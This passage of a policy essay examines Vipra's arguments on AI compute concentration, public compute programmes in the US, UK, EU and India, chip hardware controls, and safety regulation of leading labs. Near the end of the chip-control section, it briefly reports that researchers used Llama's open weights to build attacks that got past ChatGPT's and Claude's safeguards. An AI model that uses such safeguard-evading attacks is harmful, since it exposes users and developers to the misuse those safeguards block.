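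Poorer countries face a harder version of the same problem. Vipra and seven co-authors compared the compute gap between universities and industry with the gap between rich and poor countries in a June 2024 policy brief for T20 Brasil, the Brazilian round of a think-tank network that advises the G20. A country with little compute struggles to build digital public services that don't rely on big technology companies. But to build its own data centres, it has to import chips from a few foreign suppliers, and export controls may block the sale.

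The co-authors ask G20 governments to commit to open compute, including software that does not tie users to one company's chips, and to share facilities within regions. They also object to remote control mechanisms in chips.

Countries that need compute at different times can buy far fewer GPUs by sharing them. Suppose three countries each need 1,000 GPUs for four months of the year. They would have to buy 3,000 if each built its own centre, but only 1,000 if they could take turns. The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) already works on a related principle. The EU pays half the cost and the participating countries pay the rest, and researchers in one country can use machines in another. A regional centre would still need imported chips, though its larger order might give it more bargaining power.

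Open software would do more to reduce dependence on one supplier, because a country could change chips without rewriting its programs. This is politically difficult because G20 commitments don't bind governments, and the United States, as home to Nvidia and the three largest cloud providers, has less reason than most members to weaken those companies' position.

### A more hopeful case for public AI

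Sitaraman and Parek, who thank Vipra for her comments, expect more from public provision. Their study covers public models and applications as well as compute. They argue that governments can pay for valuable work that profit-seeking companies neglect, build up their own expertise and add competition to a concentrated market. They see the most promise in "public options", which governments fund and run alongside private services. One example is Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure, which is open to researchers and companies.

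The argument that running public compute builds expertise in government is persuasive even for a small scheme. Officials who run a computing service learn what it costs and how it fails, which helps them negotiate contracts and regulate private providers. A government that outsources everything has fewer chances to learn this.

The competition argument depends much more on size. Suppose a public cloud rents out GPUs at $2 an hour while private clouds charge $3. The private clouds will have to lower their prices if many of their customers can switch. If the public cloud is full or admits only academics, the private clouds can keep charging $3. Sitaraman and Parek accept that the Japanese system is small beside private infrastructure, so it is not yet evidence that a public option can restrain prices.

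They also share much of Vipra's concern, warning that outsourced provision can entrench dominant firms and that even a public cloud can lock in the dominance of the leading chip makers while it increases competition elsewhere. The remaining difference is over how far a government can get by running its own services. Davies and Vipra put more weight on regulating the private market at the same time.

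### The schemes in 2026

The US scheme has become more permanent but still depends on private partners. NSF has chosen the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a NAIRR operations centre. The award is worth $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). It pays for operating and coordinating resources, not for buying infrastructure, according to GrantExec's summary of the call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NSF reports that the pilot has supported over 800 research projects with more than 25 private-sector partners. It intends to strengthen that partnership model, so Davies and Vipra's warning about dependence still applies.

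Public compute is also limited by capacity. In August 2025, Nagar and Eaves (2025) calculated in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* that NAIRR provided the equivalent of roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which they thought was probably too little for the country's researchers, let alone other public users. NSF has since announced $100 million, about two hours of Nvidia's revenue, for state and regional AI infrastructure hubs. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the programme will start with ten hubs. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up science with AI, is far larger, at $5 billion according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026).

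Britain has made more use of public compute to change who supplies the chips. Its AI Research Resource began with £250 million for two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol, according to Salmon's *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (2026). The government wants to make the resource 20 times larger by 2030. Sitaraman and Parek write that the resource's designers avoided Nvidia because they feared becoming locked in to CUDA. That fits Dawn, which uses Intel GPUs, but Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips.

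In December 2026 the UK government awarded £146.8 million in contracts to three AI hardware developers, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai (EconoTimes, *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms*, 2026). Their systems will go into the AI Research Resource, which gives the companies an early customer. This is close to what Davies and Vipra recommended, though they may not have influenced the decision. It shows that a government can direct some of its spending away from the dominant suppliers. It won't be clear whether the new hardware can compete until researchers use it.

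British policy has also been unstable. In 2024 the government dropped a planned supercomputer in Edinburgh, estimated to cost about £900 million, and later revived the project. By September 2026 builders had completed the building's frame, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). That autumn EPCC was still arranging to buy the machine and expected the service to begin in early 2028 (EPCC, 2026). Davies and Vipra had warned that such reversals discourage private investment, and recommended ten-year funding plans that leave the choice of hardware open.

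The EU has the largest shared scheme, EuroHPC. Nagar and Eaves put its budget at about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. In August 2025 the EU planned to launch 15 "AI factories" by 2026, which combine supercomputers with support for researchers and companies. It also planned to buy nine new supercomputers, which would triple EuroHPC's AI capacity. These figures are plans and don't show how much was running by late 2026. Researchers can use EuroHPC for free, and companies can take part if they publish their results. These rules already apply the kind of conditions Davies and Vipra propose. EuroHPC also invests in European processors, but Nagar and Eaves doubt that the expansion will close Europe's compute gap.

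India initially planned to provide 10,000 GPUs and had about 38,000 available to researchers and start-ups by late 2025, according to *Computing for Power* in India's World. Private companies own the hardware and rent it out at a discount. Sitaraman and Parek report that prices were below the global level, which complicates the warning about bargaining power. Although India was buying compute specifically for AI, ten companies bid to supply it, so the government could make them compete on price. Part of the discount may reflect older chips, since the scheme favoured the lowest bidders.

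That competition was among companies that rent out GPUs, most of which India still has to import. *The Case for Open Compute Architecture*, published in April 2026 by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, accepts that the subsidies help in the short run but argues that every rupee spent on access to proprietary GPUs deepens India's dependence on American companies and exposes it to US export law. The institute wants public clusters that can use different makers' chips, and public funding for open chip-design tools. India's discounts run for an initial 36 months. If the government does not renew them, users will have to pay market prices or move to other hardware, which will be expensive for anyone whose software runs only on Nvidia chips.

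## How does she treat arguments made in the name of AI safety?

India's exposure to US export law is part of a wider dispute over who should control AI chips. The United States restricts chip exports on national security grounds, and some researchers want stronger controls to prevent dangerous uses of AI. Vipra opposed one such proposal in her May 2024 essay. Her other statements on safety appear in co-authored documents about markets and compute, and several are only a sentence or two long.

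Vipra takes the dangers of AI seriously. She and Korinek write that highly capable AI systems could cause wide-ranging and perhaps irreversible harm. She and her co-authors disagree with many safety advocates mainly about what makes companies careless and who should have the power to stop them.

### Toxic competition

Competition usually improves products because customers can leave a company that sells bad ones. The antitrust scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke call rivalry that makes products worse "toxic competition". In their FTC comment, Vipra and Myers West apply the term to cloud providers, which they say may be rushing AI products to market without adequate testing in order to keep a lead in both cloud services and AI models. Cloud providers have an extra reason to hurry because a popular AI product can also bring in cloud customers who will find it hard to leave.

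Suppose a cloud provider gains $100 million by skipping safety tests and releasing a model before its rival, with $60 million of that coming from new cloud customers. Skipping the tests causes $150 million of harm, but the provider expects to pay for only $50 million of it, so it comes out $50 million ahead. A company with no cloud business would gain only $40 million by releasing first, so it would run the tests. But if it expected to pay only $30 million for the harm, it would skip them too. Separating cloud businesses from model developers can therefore reduce the incentive to rush, but by how much depends on liability for harm.

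The evidence that the cloud business causes the rush is weak. Vipra and Myers West cite a New York Times report from December 2022 about Google's alarm at ChatGPT. But that pressure came from OpenAI, which was not a cloud provider, and it threatened Google's search engine. Vipra and Korinek also say the release of ChatGPT pushed other companies to bring their models to market quickly. If cloud companies were banned from developing models, independent labs would still have their own reasons to hurry.

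In the guide, Vipra and Myers West also argue for separation on safety grounds, saying it would make clear which company is responsible for a model's safety, security, design and data. If a bank buys an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud and the model reveals customers' details, each of the three companies can blame another. In the FTC comment, they add that a clearer division of responsibility would make it easier to require documentation and testing before a product goes on sale.

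This works better for partnerships than for an integrated company like Google, which has nobody else to blame. Splitting Google up would create several companies that could blame one another. A legislature could also assign responsibility for each kind of failure without changing who owns what.

### Controls on chips

The guide also includes a warning about safety policy, in a short passage in the introduction. Vipra and Myers West saw people with very different aims converging on compute as a way to achieve them. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running Inflection AI, wanted chip companies to sell only to firms that could show safe and ethical use. Others supported export controls to reduce existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently disempowers it, while "ignoring near-term harms". Vipra and Myers West call for such controls to be designed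 carefully, not ended. For the claim about existential risk, they cite a paper that, judging by its title, is about export controls and national security.

Vipra went much further in her own essay on hardware controls, which are chip features that would let a third party monitor the chip's use or switch it off remotely. The United States could impose them worldwide by making them a condition of export, because all the most advanced AI chips depend on American technology at some stage of production.

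Vipra expects governments to find new uses for this power. A police force, for example, may adopt facial recognition to find missing children and end up using it for mass surveillance. She had studied the Delhi police's use of the technology. A government that can stop a dangerous training run could also stop one that competes with a company it favours. Chip suppliers could gain power too, because their customers would in effect hold a temporary licence instead of owning the chip. Vipra compares this with the digital locks that tie buyers of films and other media to one seller. A new lab might need permission from its supplier or the US government to train the model it wanted.

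Supporters of hardware controls hope that rival countries could use them to check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. Vipra replies that other countries could not tell whether the United States was also making unmonitored chips or had kept a backdoor into the system. She adds that trust has to come before an agreement. That is too strong as a general rule, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to inspect each other's missile sites even though neither trusted the other's word. But that treaty let both sides inspect, and if one country designs and imposes the controls, the others can check much less.

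Vipra also argues that hardware controls would be self-defeating. If advanced chips are as valuable as US policy assumes, restrictions give China a strong reason to make its own. India, China and the EU are already supporting RISC-V, an open standard that reduces their dependence on licensed chip designs. The controls would then fail, but governments would still have new surveillance powers. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because ordinary export controls had already given China the same incentive. A chip industry also takes years to build, and some supporters of controls may only want to gain time.

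A month later, Vipra and seven co-authors took a milder position in their brief for T20 Brasil. They ask G20 governments to rule out remote hardware controls imposed "without consensus". They argue that unilateral controls would infringe other countries' sovereignty, push those countries into costly duplication of infrastructure and enable surveillance. But they would accept agreed limits on particular uses, such as autonomous weapons. The milder position may reflect her co-authors' views or the diplomatic audience, so it does not show that Vipra had changed her mind.

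Such a consensus is far off, so for now requiring it works almost like a ban. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, from the South African Institute of International Affairs, reports that 29 countries founded a Chinese-initiated organisation for AI cooperation in July 2026, and that the United States stayed away.

The co-authors also reply to the claim that a closed supply chain keeps AI out of the wrong hands, arguing that it does not prevent misuse. They are right that a closed chain alone can't prevent it, because a criminal can misuse a finished model through an ordinary account without owning advanced chips. But limits on chips can still affect who can train a new model or run one at scale. Openness also has safety risks. Vipra and Korinek describe how researchers used the published weights of Meta's Llama, the numbers that make up the trained model, to develop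 attacks that also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT and Claude.

### Safety standards for the leading labs

Although Vipra objects to hardware controls, she and Korinek propose a good deal of safety regulation for the most capable models in the 2023 paper. They argue on economic grounds that if one or a few companies dominate, dissatisfied customers have nowhere to go, so regulators have to enforce the quality that competition would otherwise encourage. Governments could set minimum safety standards, audit models against them and require companies to disclose how their models perform. They could also license developers and revoke the licence of any whose model caused certain harms.

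Vipra and Korinek borrow another idea from banking. Large banks have to hold capital in proportion to their risks, and developers of frontier models might similarly have to invest proportionally in safety research.

Safety rules can also protect the companies they regulate. An audit that costs $10 million takes 0.1 percent of a $10 billion budget but 20 percent of a $50 million one. Vipra and Korinek point out that the heads of Google and OpenAI had asked for regulation, and that OpenAI researchers had suggested restrictions on using large amounts of compute, which established companies could meet more easily. They still want safety rules, but they ask regulators to weigh safety against concentration independently of the companies' advice. Requiring every developer to spend the same percentage of its budget on safety research would reduce the problem.

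### Does concentration make AI safer?

Many safety researchers see the concentrated chip industry as an advantage. Girish Sastry and colleagues argued this in a February 2024 paper, which Vipra answers in her essay. Anyone can copy data or software unseen, but the thousands of chips needed to train a leading model are hard to hide. A government can count those chips and deny them to a particular buyer with the cooperation of only the few companies that make them. It could then see who was training large models, direct compute to useful projects and stop reckless ones. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and centralise power, and that some of the technology still needs basic research.

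Vipra accepts part of this reasoning when the subject is competition. In DFD's *Trust busters come for AI's building blocks*, a newsletter article from autumn 2023, she calls compute "a more concrete input to regulate" than data. In the essay, she acknowledges the view that concentration makes chip markets easier to regulate and prevents a reckless race. She replies mostly that this concentration gives the United States power over everyone else. This objection is serious, but it does not show that regulators could supervise a fragmented industry equally well.

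A related argument is that if five labs are close competitors, one that delays a release for three months of tests may lose customers to the other four, while a lab with no close rival can wait. Vipra and Korinek accept this reasoning in some circumstances. They write that a monopoly held by a responsible developer would be preferable to breakneck competition, because society would have more time to understand and regulate the technology.

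They also give reasons to doubt that a monopoly would work out this way. The profit motive could weaken a developer's commitment to safety. Monopoly profits could fund faster development of more powerful and riskier models, and a dominant company could use its buying power to secure more chips and staff. It would also have more money to lobby against safety rules. The lobbying argument is more convincing than the one about speed, because a monopolist could afford to develop models faster but would have less reason to do so without rivals.

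Some people in AI safety share the distrust of leading labs. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with researchers in the field, whose criticisms included that support for the leading companies had contributed to a race. The interviewees were not a representative sample, so this doesn't show how common the view is.

The safety arguments about chips and those about labs concern different layers of the market, and Vipra's antitrust remedies would affect each layer differently. Separating cloud services from model development would leave chip manufacturing as concentrated as before. Opening CUDA to other chips might bring in new chip designers, but governments could still monitor the chip supply at TSMC. Antitrust and compute regulation are therefore easier to combine here than either side suggests.

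Antitrust does much less to reduce racing between labs, and if it succeeds, it may keep more of them in business. The better answer is the other half of Vipra and Korinek's proposal, safety standards that apply to every leading developer. If all of them have to test for three months, none gains by skipping the tests. But foreign labs would have to follow the same rule, and governments would need a way to check that they did. Vipra rejects one possible method, hardware monitoring. Inspectors could visit data centres instead, though they would need each country's permission.

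Labs could also agree to slow down, but competition law may hinder this. Vipra and Korinek note that companies have had difficulty with similar agreements to reduce environmental damage. They suggest that competition authorities say in advance which safety agreements they will allow, while watching for cartels. They raise this partly because of the voluntary commitments AI companies made with White House backing in July 2023, which led to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. Vipra and Korinek could not yet tell whether the forum would lean towards cooperation or collusion.

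### The White House Accord of 2026

AI companies made new voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Vipra and Korinek wrote three years earlier, so applying their argument to the Accord is an inference, not Vipra's stated view.

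Their argument suggests that companies could capture safety rules in two ways, by making them so expensive that rivals can't comply or so weak that nobody has to change. Contrary Research's *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, from a venture investor, makes the first kind of accusation and dismisses much of the industry's talk of safety as "bluster". Investors who back challengers have an interest in that view. Recent politics gives more reason to worry about weak rules. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* contrasts the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, which concentrated on safety, with the 2025 Paris summit, which treated regulation as a possible barrier to progress.

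The signatories are established companies. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also appear on the list of key players in *Artificial Power*, a later report from Vipra's former employer, the AI Now Institute. But a voluntary accord imposes no direct cost on a start-up that has not signed it. It would become a barrier to entry if governments or large customers began demanding the same audits from every supplier.

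Weak standards are the more immediate risk. Vipra and Korinek worried that labs might evaluate one another's models and agree to be lenient. Outside auditors reduce that risk, but an auditor that depends on a lab's fees also has a reason to be lenient. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.
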